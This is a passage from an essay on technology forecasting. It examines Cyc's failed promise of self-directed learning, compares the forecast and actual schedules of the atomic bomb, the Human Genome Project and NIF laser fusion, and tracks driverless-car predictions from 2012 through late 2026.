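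There was good evidence for part of the argument. Adding chemical knowledge to DENDRAL had cut millions of candidate structures to one, and many expert systems had become competent at a narrow job with between 50 and 1,000 rules. But those programs didn't start teaching themselves when they became competent. Lenat and Feigenbaum's evidence that learning would take off came from AM and Eurisko, which had stalled. They placed every existing program so far to the left of their graph that its learning curve was still nearly flat. The curve would start flat whether it turned upwards at a million frames, at a billion, or never, so a flat start is almost no evidence for one of these possibilities over the others.

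The 1985 plan included checks along the way. Lenat and colleagues said they would rethink the entire project if, after a few years, they were not close to encoding one article of each of about 400 kinds. They also expected the number of new common-sense frames per article to fall from dozens to about 0.1 after the first few thousand articles. These were sensible tests of whether people could write common sense down and whether they would ever run out of it, but they did not test whether Cyc could use that knowledge to read. The closest test was to connect Cyc to other AI programs and see if they improved. If they didn't, the team might just have to wait, because Cyc might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve". This meant that a bad result at any size short of the final one could count as a reason to continue.

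A rough check is possible from the totals. Up to 1995 the project produced about 10,000 axioms per person-year. From then until the 2020s it added some 29 million assertions in 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. Staff spent part of that time on other things, such as software for customers, so the comparison is crude. But if Cyc had begun to learn mainly by reading, output per person should have risen many times over, and it rose by about half in almost thirty years. That looks like people getting somewhat better at typing in rules. (The later argument that language models improve as they grow also extrapolates from more input to more ability, but it had measurements from a whole range of smaller models behind it.)

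Reasoning methods, which were supposed to be no obstacle, also caused difficulties. Cyc's original language could not express much of what people say, so the team replaced it in the late 1980s with a far richer one. But programs that reason in such a rich language are extremely slow. The team had assumed that a single way of representing knowledge would do, which left them searching for a fast general method that probably doesn't exist. Lenat and Marcus call this assumption a "trap". The team instead wrote specialised reasoning programs, each quick at one kind of problem. They had 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. They kept the general-purpose reasoner as a last resort until they noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and they quietly switched it off in about 2013. Lenat called all this engineering, and it did make Cyc faster, but it was also a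 lot of work that the 1987 estimate had not included.

### The case for Cyc

Lenat and Feigenbaum had said that $50 million would be enough, so defending Cyc as underfunded means replacing their original claim with a new one. Companies now spend far more than $200 million on AI, and nobody knows what Cyc would have become on such a budget. But it isn't clear that more money would have helped. The project used two thousand person-years over four decades, an average of 50 people, while the 1987 estimate implied about 20. When Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the work, tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the number of managers grew.

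A better defence is that Cyc was useful. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic asked for its help with problems that included terrorism and insider trading. In a project that Cycorp and the clinic carried out for the US National Library of Medicine, Cyc searched for chains of causes that could explain statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, many of which were spurious. A chain leading to early osteoporosis might also imply slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could then check for in the patients' records. Ramanathan Guha, who is not a neutral judge because he worked on Cyc in its early years before later working at Google, credits it with ideas about organising knowledge that now affect most people's lives.

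Still, a program can help a hospital without leading toward general intelligence, as DENDRAL helped chemists. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for business after 31 years. Under the original plan, it should have been reading on its own for most of that time. Liu found no evidence of general intelligence, and found that Cyc's known commercial uses closely resembled the expert systems and database tools other companies sell.

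Lenat and Marcus base their own case mainly on reliability. They point out that ChatGPT told them Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc would not contradict itself like that, and it can show where every step of an answer came from. This is an advantage in medicine or law, where someone has to check the reasoning.

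Cyc's answers may still be unreliable. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of "usually true" steps can go wrong, and they say Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step is 99 percent reliable and the errors are independent, all hundred steps hold only 37 percent of the time. Cyc weighs arguments for and against each answer, which should catch some of the errors, but outsiders can't tell how many. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which favours this style of reasoning, describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system is closed. The Romeo mistake was made by a 2023 chatbot, and language models have improved greatly since then without anyone writing common-sense rules for them.

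In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of futile wishes. By 2023, Lenat believed that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine something like Cyc with a language model, which is a neural network. So even by his own account, the approach he began in 1984 had lacked a major component.

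## Three science projects with the theory in hand: the atomic bomb, the human genome and laser fusion

Lenat and Feigenbaum had little evidence for the most important step in their plan. But the people behind the atomic bomb, the Human Genome Project and laser fusion started with a well-supported theory or a working method, and they also gave dates. The bomb was somewhat late, the genome was finished early by its builders' definition of finished, and laser fusion took about five times as long as planned.

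### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and was the leading authority on it, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that there was no path to atomic power. According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago a little over nine years later.

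The remark was more reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at nuclei. Most of the protons miss, so the beam uses far more energy than it releases, and he was right that nobody would get power that way. He was wrong to extend this verdict to every other method. The method that worked uses neutrons, which nuclei don't repel because they have no electric charge. The report of his talk in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes a prediction that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research". Later that year Leo Szilard, a physicist bothered by the moonshine remark, thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. He didn't know which element would sustain one, and chemists in Berlin didn't split uranium until December 1938.

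Backreaction also reports a different explanation from the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford saw that a weapon was possible and deliberately talked it down to delay it. This is hard to check, because Rutherford's public record would look much the same if he had seen no such possibility. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not a forecast. Otherwise, Rutherford erred by assuming there were no methods beyond those he had, the opposite of the AI founders' mistake of assuming that their existing methods would be enough.

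### The atomic bomb

In early 1940 many physicists still had seemingly good reasons to think a uranium bomb would not work. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. But more than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many of these neutrons without splitting. Slowing the neutrons down helps, but the reaction then takes so long that the uranium blows itself apart before much of it has reacted, making the bomb no better than an ordinary explosive.

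In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, found a way round this. They proposed separating out the other 0.7 percent, uranium-235, which they expected fast neutrons to split easily. They calculated that the reaction would then grow at least 25,000 times as fast.

They also estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb needs. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface, so the chain reaction dies out. They calculated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus, and that a sphere could sustain the reaction if its radius was 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. Such a sphere weighs about 600 grams.

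Nobody had measured how often fast neutrons collide with uranium-235 nuclei, so Frisch and Peierls had to work out the chance of a collision from theory, and the critical mass depends heavily on it. If the chance is half what they assumed, a neutron travels twice as far, the radius doubles, and the mass rises eightfold (2 × 2 × 2), from 0.6 to 4.8 kilograms. The true chance is several times smaller than they assumed, and a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms, some eighty times their figure. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), an analysis of their physics, nevertheless calls their reasoning "fundamentally sound". Their main conclusion still held, because an aircraft could also carry 50 kilograms of uranium.

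The British government then asked a group of scientists, code-named MAUD, to investigate. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July of that year. Its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but they now thought that a bomb with about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant to separate the uranium would cost about £5 million. Imperial Chemical Industries thought that industry could produce enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose.

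The committee also claimed to know the path. Its members were "convinced that the principle is correct", although they admitted that nobody could test it on a small scale, since a lump below the critical size will not explode.

The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, 48 months after the report. The estimate had been 30 months, so the slippage ratio is 1.6.

Counting the committee's thirty months from the approval of the full-scale plants would be too generous to its estimate, because a lot of work had already been done by then. The committee did assume that work would expand at once, and warned that any delay would push the date back by the same amount. President Roosevelt approved the plants only on 28 December 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, a history of the American project. Thirty months from that day is late June 1945,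 about three weeks before the test. The Americans also spent more than $2 billion, around a hundred times what £5 million was worth, though their money paid for several plants and for the bombs themselves.

Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, made a more accurate forecast. In December 1942 he told Roosevelt that bombs might be possible in the first half of 1945 and were unlikely before then. The test came 16 days after that period ended, so the project took about as long as he predicted, a ratio of about 1. But his schedule called for enough material for six bombs by then, and the project had enough for only three by early August.

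### What the bomb's builders still had to find out

The theory of the chain reaction was sound, but the builders didn't know the best way to separate the uranium. Frisch and Peierls thought that only thermal diffusion, which uses a hot and a cold surface, could produce enough. Sixteen months later, the MAUD Committee recommended forcing a uranium gas through very fine gauze. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (March 1942), Bush listed more than two dozen contracts for these and other approaches, including centrifuges and electromagnets. He expected to choose the most promising methods by that summer.

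Choosing between the methods was difficult. In late 1942 a committee under Warren Lewis, an MIT engineer, recommended building only a small electromagnetic plant, because it believed the method could never produce enough uranium to matter in the war. James Conant, a chemist who helped run the programme, disagreed, and they settled on a medium-sized plant. That plant later did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb, using uranium that the gas and thermal methods had partly enriched. If the project had backed only its reviewers' preferred method, it would probably have had no uranium bomb in the summer of 1945.

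Plutonium gave the project a second route to a bomb. Reactors make it out of ordinary uranium, so engineers don't have to separate two nearly identical forms of uranium. But plutonium also brought an unexpected problem. The plan was to use a gun to fire one piece of material into another, a method the MAUD Committee had expected to take a month or two to work out. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* explained that this wouldn't work for plutonium, which gives off stray neutrons. These would start the reaction before the pieces were properly together, and the bomb would fizzle.

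The alternative was implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives on all sides. Groves, the general in charge of the project, had hoped to have an implosion bomb by late spring 1945, but he reported that unsolved scientific difficulties had ruled this out. He promised a uranium gun bomb for about 1 August instead. His staff solved the implosion problem in time to test the design in July, and the United States dropped the gun bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August without a full test beforehand. Even if implosion had failed, the project would have had a bomb within a week of the date Groves had promised.

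### The human genome

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), a plan by the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, estimated that the project would need about $200 million a year for about 15 years, or $3 billion in all. Many scientists doubted that the agencies could do it.

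Biologists already knew how to read DNA in 1990, but it was slow and expensive. The agencies therefore set goals for the first five years that anyone could check. They wanted to cut the cost to 50 cents a letter, read 10 million letters of human DNA, and map landmarks along the chromosomes. At that price, reading the genome's three billion letters would cost $1.5 billion, half the budget, so a failure to cut costs would have been an early warning that the plan was in trouble.

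The results were better than planned. The agencies had asked for a genetic map with 600 to 1,500 landmarks, and researchers completed one with 3,000 in September 1994. By November 2002, the cost of a finished letter of DNA had fallen below 9 cents, according to the Department of Energy's *Research Goals*.

Someone who counted only the letters sequenced would have been much more pessimistic. By October 1998, eight years into the project, researchers had finished only about 6 percent of the sequence, a rate at which the whole job would have taken more than 130 years. Yet in a new plan that month, NHGRI (1998), the US National Human Genome Research Institute, brought the deadline forward by two years, to the end of 2003. Its staff wrote that the technology was "at hand" and that sequencing capacity had to grow only two- or threefold. They were right, because the early years had gone largely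 into maps and cheaper methods. Cyc's team could report more and more assertions while the program still read badly, whereas the genome researchers had finished little of the sequence but were quickly improving the things that would determine their finishing date.

NHGRI announced on 14 April 2003 that researchers had met all the Human Genome Project's goals (*International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project*, 2003). They finished more than two years early and spent $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

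### What "complete" meant

The same announcement described what was missing. The sequence covered about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes, with fewer than 400 gaps. Researchers did not sequence a whole chromosome from end to end until 2020, when they completed the X chromosome, as *Telomere-to-telomere assembly of a complete human X chromosome* describes.

Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, filled in the remaining 8 percent for every chromosome except Y, which researchers completed in 2023. Machines read DNA in pieces, which researchers put together by matching overlaps. Some regions, such as the centromeres near the middle of chromosomes, repeat nearly the same text many times, so their pieces are as hard to place as the blue sky in a jigsaw puzzle. Nurk and colleagues combined two newer technologies. One reads about 20,000 letters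 at a time with an error rate of 0.1 percent. The other makes more mistakes but reads over 100,000 letters at a time, which is often enough to span a repeated region.

Whether the 1990 forecast was accurate depends on which of these achievements counts as completing the genome. In the table, the forecast runs from October 1990, when work under the plan began, to the promised finish at the end of 2005.

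| What counts as complete | Reached | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A rough draft of 90% of the gene-containing part | June 2000 | 0.6 |
| 95% of the gene-containing part, 99.99% accurate | April 2003 (99% achieved) | 0.8 |
| Every chromosome except Y, end to end | March 2022 | 2.1 |

The middle row uses the project's own standard, and there is a good case for it. In 1998, nearly five years before the announcement, the institute's staff wrote that "finished" meant the DNA that current technology could reliably copy and read, and that sequencing the centromeres might have to wait. So they did not invent the exception to excuse a missed deadline, although they put it in a footnote and the 2003 headline left it out.

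The exception also mattered little to most users. The sequence that Nurk and colleagues added contains 99 predicted genes for proteins, about 0.5 percent of the total. The institute had correctly said in 2003 that the gaps seemed to hold very few genes and that closing them would take new technologies. But the genome was far from complete for biologists who study centromeres.

The claim of a known path was therefore true for about 92 percent of the genome, and the project's scientists said openly that they had no method for the rest. Their 1990 plan wrongly put the number of human genes at 100,000, about five times the modern count of protein-coding genes. The error didn't delay them, because their job was to read the letters of the DNA, and they knew how many there were.

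### Laser fusion

Hydrogen bombs had proved by the 1950s that people could fuse light nuclei and release enormous amounts of energy. Physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California wanted to do the same with a laser and a speck of fuel smaller than a peppercorn. They built the National Ignition Facility, or NIF, partly to study nuclear weapons without exploding any.

In a shot at NIF, 192 laser beams enter a small metal cylinder and heat its inner walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays burn away the outside of a capsule hanging in the middle. As this material flies outwards, it pushes the rest of the capsule inwards, just as exhaust pushes a rocket. The fuel inside, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, shrinks to about a twenty-fifth of its original radius, and its centre becomes hot enough for nuclei to fuse. Each fusion releases a fast helium nucleus. If these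 nuclei heat the surrounding fuel faster than it loses heat, the burning spreads, which is called ignition. A National Academies panel used the simpler test of whether the fusion released more energy than the laser delivered.

Very little of the laser's energy reaches the fuel. Rosen (2014), a Livermore physicist, described a design in a talk in which the moving shell carries about 15 kilojoules, less than 1 percent of the laser's energy. Small energy losses can therefore ruin a shot.

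The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *National Ignition Facility* that the original plan was to finish the building in 2002 for $2.1 billion. Livermore finished it in 2009 for $3.5 billion. Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010) reported that, as of April 2010, the schedule called for a first attempt at ignition late that year and for the ignition experiments to end by September 2012. The facility had not achieved ignition by the deadline of 30 September 2012.

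The laser exceeded its design specifications, but the capsules did not behave as they had in the simulations, where the same designs ignited or came close. The ten outside reviewers whose views Crandall (2012) summarised in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* considered this mismatch the most important problem.

### What the simulations missed

The physicists knew about the effects that stopped their capsules from igniting, but they had underestimated how large those effects were. The X-rays pushed on the capsule less effectively than expected, so the shell moved too slowly. To make their simulations match the real shots, they had to correct the simulated X-rays by up to 60 percent, without knowing why the correction was needed.

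The shell also broke up too early. Tiny bumps on its surface grew as it accelerated, until shell material mixed into the hot fuel and cooled it. The designers had assumed that the X-rays could burn the shell down to 0.28 milligrams before mixing became a problem, but it began at 0.40 milligrams. It became severe above 300 kilometres per second, short of the goal of 370. A shell at 300 carries about a third less energy than an equally heavy one at 370, so slowing the shell to limit the mixing left the fuel too cool.

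The capsule also failed to stay round. If one side travels 1 percent less far than the other while the capsule shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its radius, the difference is about a quarter of the final radius, which leaves the capsule badly lopsided. The X-rays were less even than the physicists had thought, and the thin plastic membrane that held the capsule in place disturbed it more than they had expected.

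*New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) reports that Livermore physicists added these effects to their models and recalculated a shot from March 2012. A one-dimensional simulation, which treats the capsule as a perfect ball, gave 125 times as much fusion as the real shot. The best earlier two-dimensional simulation gave 15 times as much, and the new three-dimensional one gave 1.5 times. This is good evidence that the physicists had found the main causes of the discrepancy, but weaker evidence that they could predict the next shot, because they already knew this shot's result when they built the new model.

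### Who expected ignition, and when it came

Outsiders judged the ignition deadline better than the laboratory did. In April 2010, the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* reported that independent experts thought ignition on the first attempt unlikely, and that Livermore had taken four years to act on a recommendation to set up a standing committee of outside experts. At the end of May 2012, four months before the deadline, *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* (Lindl, Moses and colleagues, 2012) described the laboratory's effort as "rapidly moving forward". None of the outside reviewers who met the same day thought ignition was likely by the end of the year.

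But the outsiders' longer-range predictions were not very accurate. Several of the same reviewers were optimistic about ignition within a few years, and it took ten. Officials at the government agency that paid for NIF were more cautious. In a report to Congress that December, they wrote that it was too early to say whether the facility would ever achieve ignition. They blamed "an inadequate understanding of key physics issues", according to the trade site optics.org in *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012). They also noted that finding disagreements between simulations and experiments had been one of NIF's goals, and counted that goal as achieved.

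Livermore finally succeeded on 5 December 2022, when the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released 3.15 megajoules, about 1.5 times as much. Firing the laser took roughly 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, so NIF was still far from being a power station. Kritcher, one of the designers, described the route to this result in a lecture as a series of steps, each starting from some new understanding of the physics.

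Ignition took 152 months from April 2010, while the schedule allowed 29, a slippage ratio of about 5. A forecast from the mid-2000s, when ignition was planned for 2010, would have a somewhat lower ratio because the planned wait was longer.

Livermore's claim to know the path is harder to judge. X-rays from a laser-heated cylinder did eventually ignite the fuel, so the general approach was right. But Livermore's physicists had thought they knew enough to achieve ignition by 2012, and they needed ten more years of research.

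### Why two projects kept roughly to schedule

Three projects are far too few for reference-class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the record of similar ones. Comparing them can still rule out some simple explanations for why laser fusion ran so much later than the other two.

| | Atomic bomb | Human genome | Laser fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had anyone tested the theory or method at the relevant scale? | No | Yes, on shorter stretches of DNA | No |
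| Could the builders check subgoals early? | Yes, partly | Yes | Only after building the laser |
| Did they fund several routes? | Yes | To some extent | Mostly one |
| Did the money arrive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slippage ratio | 1.6 | 0.8 | About 5 |

Funding does not explain the difference, because all three projects received it. *So Far Unfruitful, Fusion Project Faces a Frugal Congress* (Broad, 2012) reports that NIF had cost more than $5 billion by the deadline it missed. These cases give no reason to think that a large budget makes a builder's predicted date reliable, though a lack of money can certainly stop a project.

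Having several routes clearly helped the bomb project, since the reviewers misjudged one separation method and plutonium couldn't be used in a gun-type bomb. Alternative routes mattered less for the genome. Private companies started rival efforts in 1998, one of which planned to break up the whole genome at once and reassemble it by computer. The public project's staff doubted this would work well, but they didn't need it to succeed to meet their own deadline. At NIF, physicists could vary the capsule and the laser pulse, but every variation had to work with the same laser.

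Early checks are useful only if they test the doubtful part of the plan. The genome project's early checks did, because the main doubt was about cost and speed. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago was only a partial check on the bomb. It achieved its first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, as recorded in an instrument trace reproduced by the Department of Energy (2013). This proved that neutrons from uranium could keep a reaction going, and made it much more likely that reactors could produce plutonium in quantity. But the reactor used slow neutrons in ordinary uranium, so it could not show that a bomb would explode. On 1 December, without waiting for the reactor's result, Groves had told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building production reactors.

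NIF passed many early checks too, on the power of the laser, the quality of the capsules and the precision of the instruments. These were real achievements, but almost all the doubts were about what the fuel would do at full power, which Livermore could test only after it had spent $3.5 billion.

The atomic bomb's builders couldn't test their theory at full scale until July 1945, yet they were only moderately late. Their record counts against the view that a theory must pass a full-scale test before the people building on it deserve belief. But they could measure the most important quantities, such as how often neutrons split uranium-235, on tiny samples and then calculate what a large lump would do. Livermore's physicists couldn't learn from small experiments how uneven X-rays, growing bumps and a plastic membrane would combine at full power.

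The bomb's builders also had a much larger margin for error. Frisch and Peierls got the critical mass wrong by a factor of about eighty, but the builders could correct for that by making more uranium. In November 1941 an American committee still put the critical mass anywhere between 2 and 100 kilograms, according to *The Manhattan Project*, and recommended going ahead because a bomb was practical at either end of that range. NIF's designers couldn't compensate in the same way, because they had fixed the size of the laser years before the first ignition shot. By 2012 some of the reviewers doubted that the laser had enough energy to ignite a capsule.

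## Driverless cars, 2012 to 2026

Most driverless car developers missed the dates they set by years, even though their cars are far easier to test than Livermore's fuel capsules. They can put a car on an ordinary road with an employee at the wheel and count how often the employee has to take over, whereas Livermore's physicists had to spend billions before they could test a capsule at full power.

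Their confidence had a reasonable basis. In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless cars in a mock town with four-way stops but no traffic lights. Enough cars coped that DARPA "declared victory", said Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, in a talk reported by LWN. Google began working on the problem in 2009. Chatham said the remaining work was mostly software, plus maps, which Google already knew how to make.

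### The promises

In September 2012 California's governor visited Google to sign a law allowing tests of self-driving cars. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience he was reluctant to "overpromise", according to a news report reposted as *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself*. He then said they could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would be able to experience the technology, the Mountain View Voice (2012) reported. At the same event he also made a much safer forecast, that driverless cars would be commercially available within a decade (MPR News, *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill*, 2012).

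Chris Urmson, who ran the project, told the TED conference in March 2015 that his eldest son, then 11, would be old enough for a driving test in about four and a half years, and that his team were "committed to making sure that doesn't happen", as MyJoyOnline reported. This was more a goal than a prediction, but he repeated it that autumn when a reporter asked when people could buy a driverless car, and Fortune (2015) took it as a four-year horizon. Most car executives were then saying it would take a decade or more.

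Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and has also given dates for AGI, made the boldest claims. In December 2015 he said, "I think we have all the pieces," and expected complete autonomy in about two years (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). Six months later he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and said it was less than two years away, with regulators needing at least another year. He made one large exception, for driving at 30 to 40 miles per hour in cities, which he called "dodgy" (Stone, 2016, *Musk's bold predictions*).

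In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would be able to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 (Fehrenbacher, 2016). Tesla later confirmed to investors that the drive had not happened (The Drive), and in February 2018 Musk said it could happen in three months, or six at most (Gizmodo). In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road "next year for sure", though not everywhere, because some regulators would not have approved them yet (Inverse, *Tesla Autonomy Day*). Most of these would be customers' own cars, which they could add to Tesla's ride-hailing network (CBS News).

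In August 2016, Ford promised that in 2021 it would have a high-volume driverless car, without a steering wheel or pedals, working in a ride-hailing service. According to The Next Web (2017), Ford's next chief executive still planned to deploy self-driving cars by then, and Toyota named the same year. Waymo, the company formed from Google's driverless car project, announced in March 2018 that Jaguar would build up to 20,000 cars for it in two years, for a service starting in 2020. Waymo said this fleet could provide a million trips a day.

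| Claim | Deadline | Position at the deadline | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people can experience it | September 2017 | Volunteers in Phoenix rode with a Waymo employee at the wheel | 1.6 |
| Brin, 2012: commercially available | September 2022 | Waymo had sold driverless rides in Phoenix since October 2020 | 0.8 |
| Urmson, 2015: his son needs no licence | September 2019 | Nearly all Waymo's passengers still rode with an employee at the wheel | 1.2 in suburban Phoenix, 2.1 in San Francisco |
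| Musk, June 2016: complete autonomy | June 2018 | Tesla drivers had to supervise at all times | Over 5 and rising |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | None | Over 4 and rising |
| Waymo, 2018: capacity for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Hundreds of cars | At least 1.8 and rising |
| Ford, 2016: high-volume driverless car | End of 2021 | Test cars with employees at the wheel | Ford gave up in 2022 |

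The first row counts Brin's claim as fulfilled when anyone in the service area could hail a car with nobody at the wheel. On a looser reading, which requires only that an ordinary person experience a driverless ride, it was met early, in 2015, when Google gave Steve Mahan, a blind man, a ride alone through Austin.

### The position in late 2026

Waymo said in October 2026 that it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. That is about 71,000 a day, or 7 percent of the million a day in its 2018 announcement. Its fleet is also well short of 20,000 cars. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces city-by-city estimates from Bloomberg that add up to roughly 3,600.

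The 2018 plan for 20,000 cars to provide a million trips a day also assumed that each car would make 50. California's figures for September 2026 show about 51,000 Waymo rides a day in the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is about 24 rides per car, based on Bloomberg's estimate of roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. At that rate, 20,000 cars would provide fewer than half a million trips a day. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

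But Waymo's service is growing fast. It was in 14 cities in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo's safety record is good. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million of its driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities, and found 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. They work for Waymo, and serious crashes are so rare that the exact percentage is uncertain. The sample was also too small to show much about deaths, because Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death.

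Tesla started selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a monitor, and removed the monitor from some cars in January 2026. By August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). By November Tesla ran cars with no supervisor inside in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, but its San Francisco service still had safety drivers, employees at the wheel who can take over. Private owners must still supervise their Teslas.

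Tesla did not announce its first million unsupervised miles until September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). For one week in October, it drove more miles than Waymo in Austin, and Musk declared victory, but Waymo was still driving seven times as far nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). By early December, Texas had authorised 1,958 Tesla robotaxis, about 0.2 percent of the million Musk had promised for 2020.

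Several large companies gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit at the end of 2020, nearly three years after one of its test cars killed a woman in Arizona. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. He may have been right about the profits, since Alphabet does not publish separate profit figures for its subsidiary Waymo. In 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended Cruise's permits. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the time and money that expansion would take and growing competition.

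### Miles between failures

The delay came mostly from rare situations. In Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), Urmson said that a car could meet "literally infinite scenarios", so engineers could not program a response to each. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) mentions people who run red lights or change their minds halfway, and close encounters with birds. A car that handles all the common situations can still fail, because there are so many kinds of uncommon ones that it will meet some on a long enough drive.

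In 2012, the longest Google's cars had gone without a safety-critical intervention was about 50,000 miles. Brin said this was not good enough, because there were "never enough 'nines'". He meant the nines in reliability figures such as 99.9 and 99.99 percent, where each additional nine means a tenth as many failures. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer vision work until 2022, later said that each nine takes about as much work as the one before.

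Suppose a car fails once every 1,000 miles and each tenfold improvement in reliability takes its builders two years. After four years, it fails once every 100,000 miles. The builders have removed 99 percent of the original failures and could easily think they have nearly finished, but American drivers have a crash that the police record only about once every 500,000 miles. The builders would need six more years to reach one failure every 100 million miles, which is a little less often than human drivers are involved in a death.

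The table shows how hard this is to notice from inside a car. The last column is for a hypothetical fleet of a million robotaxis that each drive 100 miles a day.

| Miles between failures | Chance of a perfect 20-mile demonstration | Chance of a perfect drive from Los Angeles to New York (2,800 miles) | Failures per day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 6% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 76% | 10,000 |
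| 100,000 | 99.98% | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 99.998% | 99.7% | 100 |
| 100 million | Over 99.9999% | 99.997% | 1 |

Someone who takes a few short rides can't distinguish the first row from the last. Even the coast-to-coast drive would have been weak evidence, because a car that fails once every 10,000 miles would probably complete it, yet a million such cars would fail 10,000 times a day. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner reported crossing the country without taking over, but he supervised from the driver's seat the whole way. Not every failure causes a crash, so the last column counts dangerous moments more than accidents.

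The idea that each added nine of reliability takes the same work is a rule of thumb, and it is optimistic unless testing grows too. Google's cars drove about 10,000 miles a week in 2015. If they failed once every 1,000 miles, engineers would have ten failures a week to learn from, but if they failed once every 10 million miles, engineers would wait about 19 years for one. Companies therefore need far larger fleets, or good simulators, to keep improving at the same pace.

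Waymo's reports to California give a rough idea of how fast its cars actually improved. Its test drivers took over about once every 5,100 miles in 2016 and about once every 30,000 miles in 2020, a sixfold improvement in four years. The comparison is imperfect because each company decided which takeovers to report and Waymo did not test on the same streets throughout.

Musk also knew about rare cases. In the December 2015 interview, he said that demonstrations were easy and production software was hard. He mocked a hacker who had built a self-driving car in his garage, saying that its 2,000 lines of code could not cover "the 8 billion corner cases of earth". He then predicted that Tesla would finish in two years. The founders of AI had likewise known about the combinatorial explosion and underestimated it.

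### Whether the builders knew the way

Google's approach turned out to be broadly right. In 2012 its cars used cameras, lasers, radar and detailed maps, with software that improved as they drove more. Waymo's taxis still work this way, and nobody had to find a fundamentally different approach. On a stricter reading, the 2012 approach was incomplete, because the engineers later depended on neural networks, which had their breakthrough in image recognition that autumn, around the time Brin spoke. But Brin had not claimed that Google had nothing left to discover.

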